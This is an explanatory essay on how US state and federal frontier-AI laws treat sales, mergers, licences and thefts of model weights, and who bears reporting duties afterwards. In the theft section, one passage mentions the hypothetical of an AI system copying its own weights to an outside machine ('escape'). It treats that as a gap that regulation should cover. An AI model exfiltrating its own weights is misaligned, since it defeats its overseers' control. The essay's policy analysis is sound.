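# Transfers of frontier AI model weights: what rules count as a transfer, and whether succession and acquisition should be exempt

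## Model weights and the rules that track who holds them

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Several governments now require the companies that train the most capable models to publish safety plans, report serious accidents and identify themselves to an authority. Those companies can merge, go bankrupt, be bought, or sell one model while keeping everything else they own. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which of these events count as a transfer of the weights, who carries the duties afterwards, and whether a transfer that comes with the takeover of a whole company should be exempt. There is little AI-specific law on these points, and what exists is recent.

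### What weights are, and what a copy gives its holder

A neural network passes signals through layers of simple units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit's signal counts in the next. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, describes weights as the numbers that scale these signals at each step until the network produces an output. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's order on AI, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's output for a given input. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from roughly random values and adjusting them repeatedly until the model's outputs improve.

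Training is the expensive part of making a model, and whoever obtains the weights skips that bill and pays only to run the model. A file of 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Producing one word, or piece of a word, takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 2 × 10^11 operations. Biden's order singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and with that much computing a 100-billion-weight model could produce some 500 trillion words or pieces of words. Running the model also requires a program that applies the weights in the right order and chips with enough memory, but a buyer will normally get the program with the file and can rent the chips.

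A holder can also change the model. Further training on a modest amount of new data, called fine-tuning, changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. Developers build many of their safeguards either into the weights, by training the model to refuse certain requests, or around them, as filters on what users send and receive. Anyone who uses the model over the internet is subject to both, and the developer can cut off their access, but someone who has the file can leave out the filters and try to train away the refusals. The 2023 order's definition therefore covered a model that a person could easily modify to show dangerous abilities, even if ordinary users only saw it with safeguards on.

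Handing over model weights means copying a file, so the seller still has the original unless someone deletes it, whereas a person who sells a gun or a lathe no longer has it. Deletion is hard to prove because a second copy on another machine leaves no trace on the first. A thief also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for months. A gun register tracks one object as it changes hands, but officials keeping a register of weights have to add an entry for each new holder and can remove the previous holder only by taking someone's word that the weights were deleted.

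Copying also separates roles that usually go together for a physical object. A developer may have legal title to a model (ownership) while a cloud company keeps the file on its machines (possession), a parent company decides what happens to it (control), and millions of customers use it without holding a copy (access). A rule that mentions only one of these will not cover changes in the others.

### What an authority wants to know about holders

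Officials first need to identify the company that holds the weights, which can be hard when it trades under several names and is owned by others. Among AI laws, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the most detailed rule for this. It requires the largest developers to file a statement of their ownership, business addresses and points of contact, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains.

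The rules also cover how well the holder guards the weights. The 2023 order called for reports on both physical and cybersecurity measures, and of the nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks that CSIS compared, only Anthropic's proposal had no security measures. The risk of theft grows with each transfer. If two companies hold the same weights, a thief will target the one with weaker security, so a good report from the original developer doesn't show that the weights are safe with the buyer.

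The last item is whom to call when something goes wrong. New York's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report such an incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the police or another public safety agency if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If officials hear of an incident first, they need a contact on file to reach the company. An outdated record does the most harm here, because officials would call a company that sold the model last year.

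### The 10^26 threshold and the federal attempt of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights and abilities that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The reports had to cover training plans, the results of safety tests, and "the ownership and possession of the model weights". Including possession as well as ownership is useful because it covers a company that merely stores a copy for someone else. But the order did not separately require companies to announce a sale, so a sale would have come to light only as a change in what the developer reported "on an ongoing basis".

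Until Commerce chose its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These thresholds count total operations, not operations per second. The order's separate threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations, and real clusters take longer because they run below their theoretical maximum. The model file doesn't show how many operations were used in training, so a buyer who wants to know whether a model falls under the rules has to rely on the developer's records.

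Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, then tried to make the reporting permanent through a draft rule. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) dates the draft's release to 9 September 2024, and the Federal Register published the official text, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), two days later. The Bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations.

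Under the draft, a company would email the Bureau each quarter if it had conducted a training run above 10^26 operations, planned one within six months, or was acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a large enough computing cluster. The Bureau would send back questions, which had to cover who owned and possessed the weights and how the company protected them. The company would have 30 days to answer. After its last such activity, it would keep filing for seven more quarters to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

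Under this text, a company would have had to notify the Bureau when it bought a cluster, but not when it bought a finished model. A company that bought weights and never ran a training job of that size would have had nothing to report, and fine-tuning the purchased model would have counted only if the fine-tuning alone passed 10^26. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that New York now adds a developer's later fine-tuning to the original training. The draft was less clear about sellers. Under the explanatory notes, a company would use the seven closing reports to confirm that nothing in its last report had changed, which would be untrue after a sale of weights. Under the regulation itself, it would confirm only that there were no new training runs or clusters, which it could truthfully do the day after a sale. The draft defined "company" to include a "legal successor",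 but the duty to file fell on "covered U.S. persons", and the definition of that term does not mention successors. The Bureau seems not to have considered what happens when a model changes hands.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before anyone had to find out how this would work. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it as one of 78 rescinded items, and his letter to Congress that March, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms the date. Another order that January (Federal Register, 2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the reporting rule as proposed but not finalised, though its copy of the text dates from November 2024.

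### Frontier AI laws as of December 2026

States have taken up the regulation that the federal government dropped. California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and on 10 November the state opened the portal where large developers must register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Both laws use the 10^26 threshold and apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its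 duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Its thresholds are lower than the American ones, and CSIS notes that EU regulators can also designate smaller models directly.

### Four kinds of rule

These rules forbid different things, though all of them are called "AI regulation". Suppose a developer agrees on 1 March to sell a copy of a frontier model to another company.

Under a reporting regime, the sale is lawful as soon as the parties sign. The violation is failing to report a required fact, or reporting it late or falsely. The 2024 Commerce draft was a rule of this kind, as are the incident-reporting rules in California and New York.

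A registration duty goes further by making some activity unlawful for anyone not on file. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the official text of one section of the RAISE Act, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. (A change of owner affects that statement, a point that belongs with the question of who answers for a model after a sale.) The penalty for failing to file can reach $1,000 a day. A buyer under such a duty must file before it runs the model, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone that it should be allowed to run it.

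Under a licensing regime, the sale of a model, or the buyer's use of it, is unlawful until an official approves it, and the official can refuse. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful models in 2023, but the idea has since lost support. None of the three state laws requires a licence. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was strict, but it wasn't a licensing requirement, because developers would have judged the risk themselves and been held accountable for that judgement later. The governor's amendments removed the ban. At the federal level, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the executive order of June 2026 as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring formal licensing or preclearance.

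Export controls depend on where the weights are going and who will receive them. A developer could sell weights to a domestic buyer without considering these controls, but might need a government licence to sell the same file to a buyer abroad. The controls can also cover foreign nationals inside the country, as a June 2026 federal directive on two Anthropic models did.

If lawmakers exempt mergers from a reporting regime, the authority may never learn that the model has a new holder. Exempting mergers from a licensing regime removes the authority's power to block the deal, but the authority can still learn of it if a separate duty to give notice remains. People who argue about "exempting acquisitions" often don't say which exemption they mean.

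### Share sales, asset sales and mergers

Most transfers of valuable weights will happen inside a business deal, and lawyers sort these deals into a few basic forms.

In a share sale, the buyer purchases the company's shares from its shareholders. The company keeps its property, contracts and debts, and only the people in charge of it change. If a phone maker buys all the shares of an AI lab, for example, the lab still owns its model, and the file stays on the lab's servers.

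In an asset sale, the company itself sells particular things it owns. The buyer gets those things and generally takes on only the debts and duties that it agrees to or that some law attaches to the purchase. For example, a lab that wants to leave the chatbot business might sell its model's weights and code to a rival and carry on with its robotics work.

When two companies merge into one, the surviving company takes over all of the other's assets and debts by operation of law, without a separate handover of each item. For example, if two labs merge and the smaller one ceases to exist, its weights belong to the larger one from the day the merger takes effect.

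Each kind of deal makes an authority's records inaccurate in a different way. After the share sale, the lab's name on file is still correct, but the information about its owners is out of date. After the asset sale, the holder's name is wrong, the description of how the weights are secured is very likely wrong too, and the seller may still have a copy of them. After the merger, the company on file no longer exists.

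## What counts as a transfer

When a lab sells its chatbot's weights to a rival, the rival usually gets legal title, a copy of the file, the power to decide how to use the model, and the ability to run it. Many other deals change only one or two of these. A rule on transfers has to specify which of these changes triggers its requirements, and the choice matters because lawyers can often restructure a deal to avoid that change.

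### Ownership

An ownership rule applies when legal title passes to someone else. For example, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". Officials can check compliance with an ownership rule fairly easily, because a sale of title normally leaves a dated contract naming both parties. The rule covers asset sales and mergers in which the developer is absorbed into another company.

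An ownership rule misses anyone who gets a copy of the weights without getting title to it. A lab could give a rival the file and a permanent right to run and modify the model, call the contract a licence, and remain the legal owner. The rule also misses theft, because a thief doesn't acquire title. It doesn't cover a share sale either, because the lab owns the weights before and after. A 2025 version of New York's RAISE bill had an even narrower test. It would have treated a buyer as the new developer only if the seller kept no intellectual property rights.

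The same rule can also require an unnecessary filing. Companies often assign intellectual property to a subsidiary for tax reasons, and a developer that did this would have to renew its statement even if the weights never left its servers. It can also be unclear who owns the weights. The RAISE Act does not define "ownership". It is also unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a training program produced, so developers rely heavily on secrecy and contracts.

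### Possession

A possession rule applies when someone new gets a copy of the weights. This is closer to officials' concerns, since anyone who has the weights can run them, alter them or have them stolen, regardless of who legally owns them.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, based a permit on this idea in its April 2024 model law. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section review by the blogger Zvi (2024), a company working with a "high-concern" system, meaning one at or near the frontier or with a capability that could pose major security risks, would have needed separate permits for its hardware, for training, for the weights and for deployment. The weights permit would have covered possession of only one particular set of weights, so a buyer would presumably have needed its own permit before taking delivery. In scoring an application,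 officials would have considered how dangerous the weights were and how well the applicant knew its customers' real identities, prevented theft and limited access to people with the proper permits. A seller that gave the weights to a company without a permit would have put its own permit at risk.

A year later, the Center for AI Policy published a new version, *Model Legislation* (2025), which still asks for permits but bases them on audits by independent private firms. On the page introducing the proposal, the group concedes that it was ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing in mid-2025, but calls it close to the minimum needed to protect humanity.

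Possession rules miss share sales, because the file stays where it was. They also cover much routine engineering, because a large developer makes backups and keeps copies in several data centres, often on another company's machines. If that company stores an encrypted file and only the developer has the key, it isn't obvious that the company possesses the weights in any useful sense. It may possess them once the model runs on its chips, because the chips need the weights in decrypted form.

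Some products also give the customer a copy of the model. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a federal statute drafted by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), lists "on-device distribution" as one way to provide a model, alongside publishing the weights and serving the model over the internet. Frontier models are currently too big for a phone, but a possession rule that covered smaller models would make everyone with one on their phone a recipient. Export law has its own terms, and the federal rule of January 2025 covered any "export, reexport, or (in-country) transfer" of certain weights, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

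### Control

A control rule applies when a new person gains the power to decide what happens to the weights. Of the four tests, only this one covers a share sale, which can change who controls the company without changing the file, the title or the users.

Deciding how much influence amounts to control is difficult. Ball's draft treats one company as controlling another if it has at least 25 percent of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the board, or otherwise has a controlling influence. He uses this definition to add up the spending and users of related companies, not to detect transfers, but a legislator might draw the line for transfers in the same place. The RAISE Act also defines an "affiliate" by control but gives no percentage. In the Act's disclosure statement, a developer that is privately held, or has a privately held parent, must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent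 or more. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only stakes of 50 percent or more.

If a fund buys 30 percent of the voting shares in an AI lab, it controls the lab under Ball's definition. In New York, a private lab would have to add the fund to its list, and would probably have to renew its statement because the information had materially changed. A publicly traded lab wouldn't have to list the fund, even though the fund might have the same influence over the weights.

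Control can also concern a particular copy. Ball asks courts in injury cases to consider who had "material control", which requires both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify the system in the setting where the harm arose. Requiring both makes sense for assigning blame in a lawsuit, but it would be a poor test for whether a transfer has occurred. If a thief ran a stolen copy that caused harm, nobody would have material control over it, because the thief would lack the legal authority and the developer, even if it kept that authority, would lack the practical ability.

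Some safety duties only make sense for copies of a model that the developer controls. California's 2024 AI bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Baker McKenzie lists this among the requirements that the legislature dropped the following year. A developer can switch off its own servers, but to shut down a copy it has sold, it would need the buyer's cooperation or some technical means of disabling the buyer's machines.

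### Access

An access rule applies when someone new can use the model, with or without the file. It covers licences, public releases and ordinary sales of access over the internet. It does not cover a share sale if the lab's users stay the same, or a copy that someone stores but cannot run.

Taken literally, an access rule would apply every time a customer signed up. Lawmakers usually avoid this by attaching the duty to a model's launch rather than to each new user. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 act fell between the two. According to Zvi, its deployment permit covered the final version of a model and a specific set of users, and the company had to reapply if it substantially changed either. He thought this made sense for the model but wondered how it would work for a user base. Limiting a permit to specific users might work better for weights than for chatbots, since a developer knows when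 it licenses its weights to another company.

The current federal arrangement also depends on access. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 as a voluntary framework in which developers can let the government examine certain advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. A private sale of weights to one company isn't a public release, so the framework doesn't seem to cover it. The framework's details might still cover such a sale, but the administration reportedly finalised those details in early August without publishing them (Center for American Progress, 2026).

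### Is a sale to an acquirer "deployment"?

Most AI laws and bills attach their main duties to "deployment" rather than "transfer", so whether a sale of weights triggers those duties depends on how each text defines deployment.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) explicitly included selling in its definition of "deploy", which was a developer's action to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a covered model "outside the custody of the developer". Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

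Suppose a lab wanted to sell the weights of its public chatbot to a rival, and the model was above the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The lab would have had to test the model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, using an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, and then send the office written notice and the results. The office could open a review, with 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it and five more days to announce the result. If it found that the lab hadn't done enough to reduce the risks, it could prohibit the deployment.

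The lab could then ask for a second review on the same timetable and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had another 90 days to decide. A lab that used every stage could have spent 280 days under review, plus the time it took to prepare its papers. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison. Breaches of the bill's other duties carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

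The penalties are heavy, but the rule has several gaps. The bill called the process a "pre-deployment review", but no clause required a seller to wait for the result. It banned only the deployment of models that the office had already prohibited, so a lab might have been able to deliver the weights the day after filing its notice. The Commerce Department could have closed this gap by regulation, since the bill let it set timelines.

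The review also concerned the model and the company deploying it. Officials would have examined the test results and checked that the seller was following the rules, but none of the review's listed elements required them to ask who the buyer was or how it guarded its servers. This is close to the wrong inquiry for a sale of weights, because the sale changes who can use the model's capabilities and leaves the capabilities themselves the same.

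Only a developer could "deploy" a model under the bill, and a buyer would have become a developer by fine-tuning the weights, so one that resold them unchanged could arguably have done so without giving any notice. The bill also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". That would include a hosted chatbot, but the sale of an unreleased model, the kind a thief would most want, might not have been covered unless the lab's own staff counted as users.

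In a share sale, the shareholders sell their shares and the developer keeps custody of the weights, so the acquisition would not have been a deployment. A developer that survived a merger would also have kept the weights. The bill did not settle whether a merger in which the developer disappeared would have been a deployment. One could argue that by signing the merger agreement, the developer took an "action" to provide access to someone else, or that the surviving company took the developer's place and custody was never broken.

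Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer deploys a frontier model by letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Delivering weights to the buyer in an asset sale easily fits this definition, since the buyer is a third party and can do all of these things with the weights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California's definition also depends on making a model available.

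New York's rule has an exception, however, for making a model available mainly so that someone can develop or evaluate it. This lets the buyer's engineers test the model before a deal closes without triggering the rule. S.5616 had no such exception, so even letting an outside safety tester use the model would have counted as providing access. But the New York exception might also cover the sale itself if the buyer plans to keep training the model. A lawyer could argue that the seller has made the model available for "developing" it, and it's hard to say whether a court would agree.

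The answer will make little difference for many sales. In New York, deployment triggers a public transparency report only when the model is new or substantially modified. If the chatbot is already on the market, selling its weights unchanged doesn't require another report. If the model has never been released, the seller must publish the report by the time of delivery, with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to publish. The report doesn't have to name the buyer, so if New York learns of a sale, it will be through the ownership clause.

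Congress may yet adopt a similar definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, defines "deploy" almost exactly as New York does. It also counts a significant change in how a model is deployed as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. One of its examples is "releasing a model weight". That phrase probably refers to publication, but a lab that had only offered its model over the internet would also make a significant change by giving the weights to another company. The bill directs the Commerce Department to write criteria for such modifications, and the department could use them to specify whether a private sale counts.

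S.5616 had no exemption for inheritance, succession, acquisition or operation of law. New York exempts only accredited universities engaged in academic research and the bodies of Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium, so its exemptions depend on who has the model rather than how they got it. A limited search found no AI bill, model law or treaty draft that lists exempt transfers.

### Six hard cases

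The table shows whether each of the four tests would treat an event as a transfer. In the first two cases the developer delivers the file, and in the fine-tuning case a licensed customer adapts its copy and sells the result to another company.

| Case | Ownership | Possession | Control | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller keeps a copy | Yes | Yes, though the seller still has one | Yes, over the buyer's copy | Yes, though the seller can still use the model |
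| Exclusive licence | No | Yes | Depends on the contract | Yes |
| Storage with a cloud provider | No | Yes, but doubtful if the file is encrypted | No | No, unless the provider can run it |
| Copy held in escrow | No | Yes | Only when the agent releases it | Only when the agent releases it |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Of the new weights at most | Yes | Yes, over the derivative | Yes |
| Move between two subsidiaries | Only if title moves too | Yes | No | Yes, for the recipient's staff |

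Any rule written for physical goods works poorly when the seller of a model keeps a copy. If the law applies when someone "disposes of" a model, the seller can argue that it hasn't disposed of anything. A rule that applies when someone acquires a copy avoids this argument. The authority still needs to know that there are now two holders. New York's disclosure statement doesn't have to name other companies with copies, although the state office can ask for more information.

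Exclusive licences are the easiest way around an ownership rule. The owner can promise not to license the model to anyone else, and even not to use it itself, leaving it with little more than legal title. Both S.5616 and New York's definition of "deploy" would cover the delivery of the file. New York's ownership clause might not cover the licence unless a court decided that it was really a sale, whatever the contract called it.

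S.5616 did not define "custody", so it was unclear whether moving weights to rented cloud servers would have counted as a transfer. If custody meant physical care of the file, the weights would have left the developer's custody, and the answer would have depended on whether the developer had provided "access". If custody included files that others keep on the developer's instructions, there would have been no transfer. The second reading is more sensible, because otherwise many developers would have needed a review before they could back up their own work. New York's test avoids most of this difficulty because it depends on whether a third party received the model for use, modification or copying, and a storage company receives it for none of those purposes.

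In an escrow arrangement, a neutral agent keeps a copy of the weights and must give it to a named customer if a stated event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a supplier fails. The agent possesses the weights from the first day but may have no right to run them. The customer gets control and access later, possibly after the developer has stopped operating. S.5616 counted only actions by the developer as deployments, so it would have been hard to treat the agent's release of the file as one. The developer's original deposit might have qualified, but then the review would have taken place years before anyone could use the copy.

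The status of a fine-tuned model depends on whether the law treats it as a new model or as a version of the old one. Fine-tuning may change the weights only slightly, so someone who receives the derivative gets nearly everything that was expensive to develop in the original. S.5616 and Ball's draft both treat the company that does the fine-tuning as a developer. New York counts the computing used for both the original training and the fine-tuning when it measures a model, but its definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much computing the developer itself used. A customer that used a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations for fine-tuning would probably not qualify, so the developer's duties would not apply to its sale of the derivative.

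Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file. Anyone who buys only that file still needs the original model to use it, so the sale transfers the modification but not the frontier model. A rule on derivatives should distinguish this sale from the sale of a complete modified copy.

A move between subsidiaries leaves the same parent in control, so it isn't a transfer under the control test, even though it can put the weights in a different building with weaker security. In New York, the answer depends on whether a sister company is a "third party", which the Act doesn't define. In ordinary business language it isn't one, though in law it is a separate person. The Act does define "affiliate", but uses the definition to calculate whether a group of companies exceeds the $500 million revenue threshold. Borrowing the definition of "affiliate"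 wouldn't help much under the House bill, which mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary the parent owns directly.

Possession is the only test that gives at least a qualified yes in every row of the table. A rule based on it would be hard to evade, but developers would have to report a transfer whenever they changed cloud providers or moved a copy of the weights within the corporate group. Lawmakers who chose it would need exemptions for storage, escrow and internal moves before they even considered mergers. They would also need a control test, because a share sale can change who controls the company without creating a new copy of the weights.

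### Theft and public release

Transfer rules usually require one of the parties to file something, preferably before the handover. This doesn't work for theft, because a thief won't file and the victim can't give advance notice. The developer can only guard the weights beforehand and report the loss afterwards, so lawmakers put these duties into provisions on security and safety incidents.

Those provisions do use the word "transfer", but they use it to mean taking the weights without permission. California's large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer", according to DLA Piper (2025), and New York's text adds that the threat may come from "internal or external parties". This meaning would cover an employee copying the weights onto a private drive, but not a company selling them with its board's approval.

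The reporting duties have a large gap. California treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, and New York has the same condition. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might not have to report the theft to either state under this heading. The authority would then have an accurate record of the developer without knowing that someone else also had the model.

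Several proposals would close the gap. The FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised access to weights as an incident even if no one is hurt, and Ball's draft does the same for unreleased weights. A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature lists theft, misappropriation, "inadvertent release" and "escape". Including "escape" matters because an AI system could conceivably copy its own weights to an outside machine. A rule written for two contracting parties would not cover that case, because there would be no seller and perhaps no human recipient.

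When a developer publishes weights for anyone to download, a register of holders would be unworkable because there are too many recipients. The developer may not know who takes a copy, and those people can pass the file to others. It also can't recall the copies if it later finds a dangerous capability, so the only useful time to intervene is before publication.

For this reason, policymakers tend to treat openly available weights separately. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the federal government collect and evaluate evidence about such models, and regulate where the evaluation justified it. S.5616 was unusual in putting open release and private sale in the same definition. Its review suited open release much better, because an open release has no buyer to vet and officials can examine only the model's abilities.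 The Center for AI Policy's 2024 permit system would have been difficult for open developers to satisfy, because it scored developers partly on how well they limited access to people with permits.

Selling a model after its weights have been publicly released transfers very little apart from title. California and New York require developers to describe how they secure weights only if those weights are unreleased. New York's ownership clause covers released weights too, so selling an openly available frontier model would still require a renewed disclosure statement.

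## Who answers for a model after it is sold

Suppose a large AI lab sells the weights of its chatbot on 1 March 2027 to a retailer that has never trained a model and plans to run this one for its own customers. In May a customer uses the model to make a biological weapon, and several hundred people die. New York's RAISE Act requires a report to the state within 72 hours, but it is unclear which company would have to send it. That would have depended on the wording of the sale contract under the version Governor Hochul signed in 2025. Under the version that takes effect in January 2027, possibly neither company would have to report.

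The problem arises when a lab sells the model itself. If the retailer bought the lab's shares instead, the company that trained the model would still exist and owe the duties.

### The successor clause of 2025

The text that Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), placed its duties on "large developers". It defined these as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for training such models. If a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the definition treated the recipient as the large developer from then on.

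The clause had no size test, so the retailer would have become a large developer without spending anything on training. It would have needed a written safety protocol before it ran the model, because "deploy" in this version included using a model. It would also have had to review the protocol every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one.

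Some of these duties depended on work that the retailer hadn't done. A large developer had to keep records of its safety tests, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterwards. The lab had run those tests, and the clause didn't require it to hand over the results, so a careful buyer would have made that a term of the contract.

The bigger weakness was that the clause moved responsibility to the buyer only if the seller kept no rights to the model. If the lab had sold the chatbot but kept a licence to use it in research, the lab would have remained the large developer, responsible for a model running on someone else's servers, and the retailer would have had no duties. The two companies could therefore have chosen who answered to the state by adding or removing one line of the contract, regardless of which was better placed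 to prevent an accident. A lab that wanted to be rid of its duties would have kept no rights, while a buyer that wanted to avoid them would have insisted that the lab keep a token licence.

A lab could also have used the clause to shed its duties without giving up the model, by assigning all the rights to a subsidiary with no money, which would then have become the responsible developer. The bill before the New York State Legislature in March 2025 had the same successor clause but also included a safeguard. It required courts to ignore the separation between affiliated companies, and hold them jointly liable, if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. Legislators dropped the safeguard before the bill reached the governor but kept the successor clause.

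### Why the clause disappeared

Hochul signed the 2025 text on the condition that the legislature formally pass agreed amendments, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the text would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

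The amending act repealed and replaced the whole article. Much of the new text is close to California's SB 53, whose definitions have no successor clause. New York's clause probably disappeared because the drafters started from a different text, and there is no sign that anyone decided buyers should be free of the duties. By its own terms, the December text took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March, so New York may have had a successor clause in force for eight days.

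In court, the retailer could still argue that the legislators had a clause covering exactly its situation and removed it. The state could reply that the legislators replaced the whole text at once, for reasons unrelated to sales, so the omission proves little.

### "Has trained"

Under the 2026 text, a frontier developer is a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, using or intending to use more than 10^26 operations. Because this test depends on past conduct, the lab that trained the chatbot remains a frontier developer after the sale, even if it never trains another model, and the retailer doesn't become one by buying the model. The National Law Review similarly advises businesses that buying or using someone else's AI does not automatically make them frontier developers, although its guide is written for ordinary customers, not buyers of weights.

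Many likely buyers would be covered anyway. The definition applies to companies rather than individual models, so a rival lab that has trained its own frontier model is already a frontier developer when it buys another. If the rival and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is also a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework that applies to its frontier models. A buyer would also become a frontier developer if it began its own training run above 10^26 operations, though ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

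Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a growing lab can buy a major model well before the heavier duties apply to it. Suppose a lab that has trained one frontier model earned $300 million in 2026. It buys the chatbot in March 2027 and earns $700 million that year. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, ten months after the purchase. Until then it must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report on any new model, but it does not need a safety framework or a disclosure statement. The Attorney General can seek fines only from large frontier developers, so the Act provides no such fine if the lab neglects its basic duties before 2028.

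The retailer is the hard case. It has not trained a model, so on a literal reading it owes no framework, transparency report or incident report. The lab is still a frontier developer, but it has to report only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and after the sale it can argue that the chatbot is no longer "its" model.

If "its" refers to models that a company owns, nobody has to report the deaths in May. If it refers to models that a company trained, the lab has to report them, but its 72 hours would start only when it concluded, or learned enough to reasonably believe, that an incident had occurred. It might learn this from the newspapers. The second reading would also create a gap elsewhere in the Act, because a rival lab could say that its own safety framework doesn't cover a model it bought and didn't train. A court could avoid both gaps by holding that "its"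 covers both models a company has trained and models it owns, but the text doesn't require that. The retailer could still report the deaths voluntarily, because the Act lets any member of the public report an incident.

The same difficulty appears when a lab moves a model to a sister company that has trained nothing. The Act counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold but does not attribute one affiliate's training to another. The state could argue, with good reason, that two sister companies under the same management could count as one person that has trained a frontier model, because the Act's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". That argument would be hard to apply to a lab and an unrelated retailer after an ordinary sale.

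### The penalty on "any person"

One provision in the 2026 text might still apply to the retailer. The ban on operating without a current disclosure statement applies to a "large frontier developer", but the penalty in section 1428(5) applies if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a model without one "as required by this section". The state office can impose the $1,000 daily fine only after notice and a hearing.

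The state could argue that the legislators chose different words because they meant different people. "Operates" describes what the retailer does, and someone can operate a model without having trained it. Section 1428 also calls the company that files the statement "such owner" three times, without having mentioned an owner before. That looks like a drafting slip, but it suggests that somebody expected the model's owner to file the statement. And requiring a new statement after a transfer of ownership would have little point if the new owner never had to file one.

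The retailer would point to the words "as required by this section". The section requires only large frontier developers to file a statement, so a company that isn't one hasn't missed a required filing. The form also requires the identity of "the large frontier developer", which the retailer couldn't truthfully claim to be. The state's reading would also have strange results if taken literally. A hospital that ran a licensed copy of a model could face a daily fine because the developer had forgotten to renew its paperwork. The provision also refers to a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, which is some evidence that nobody checked this paragraph closely against the rest.

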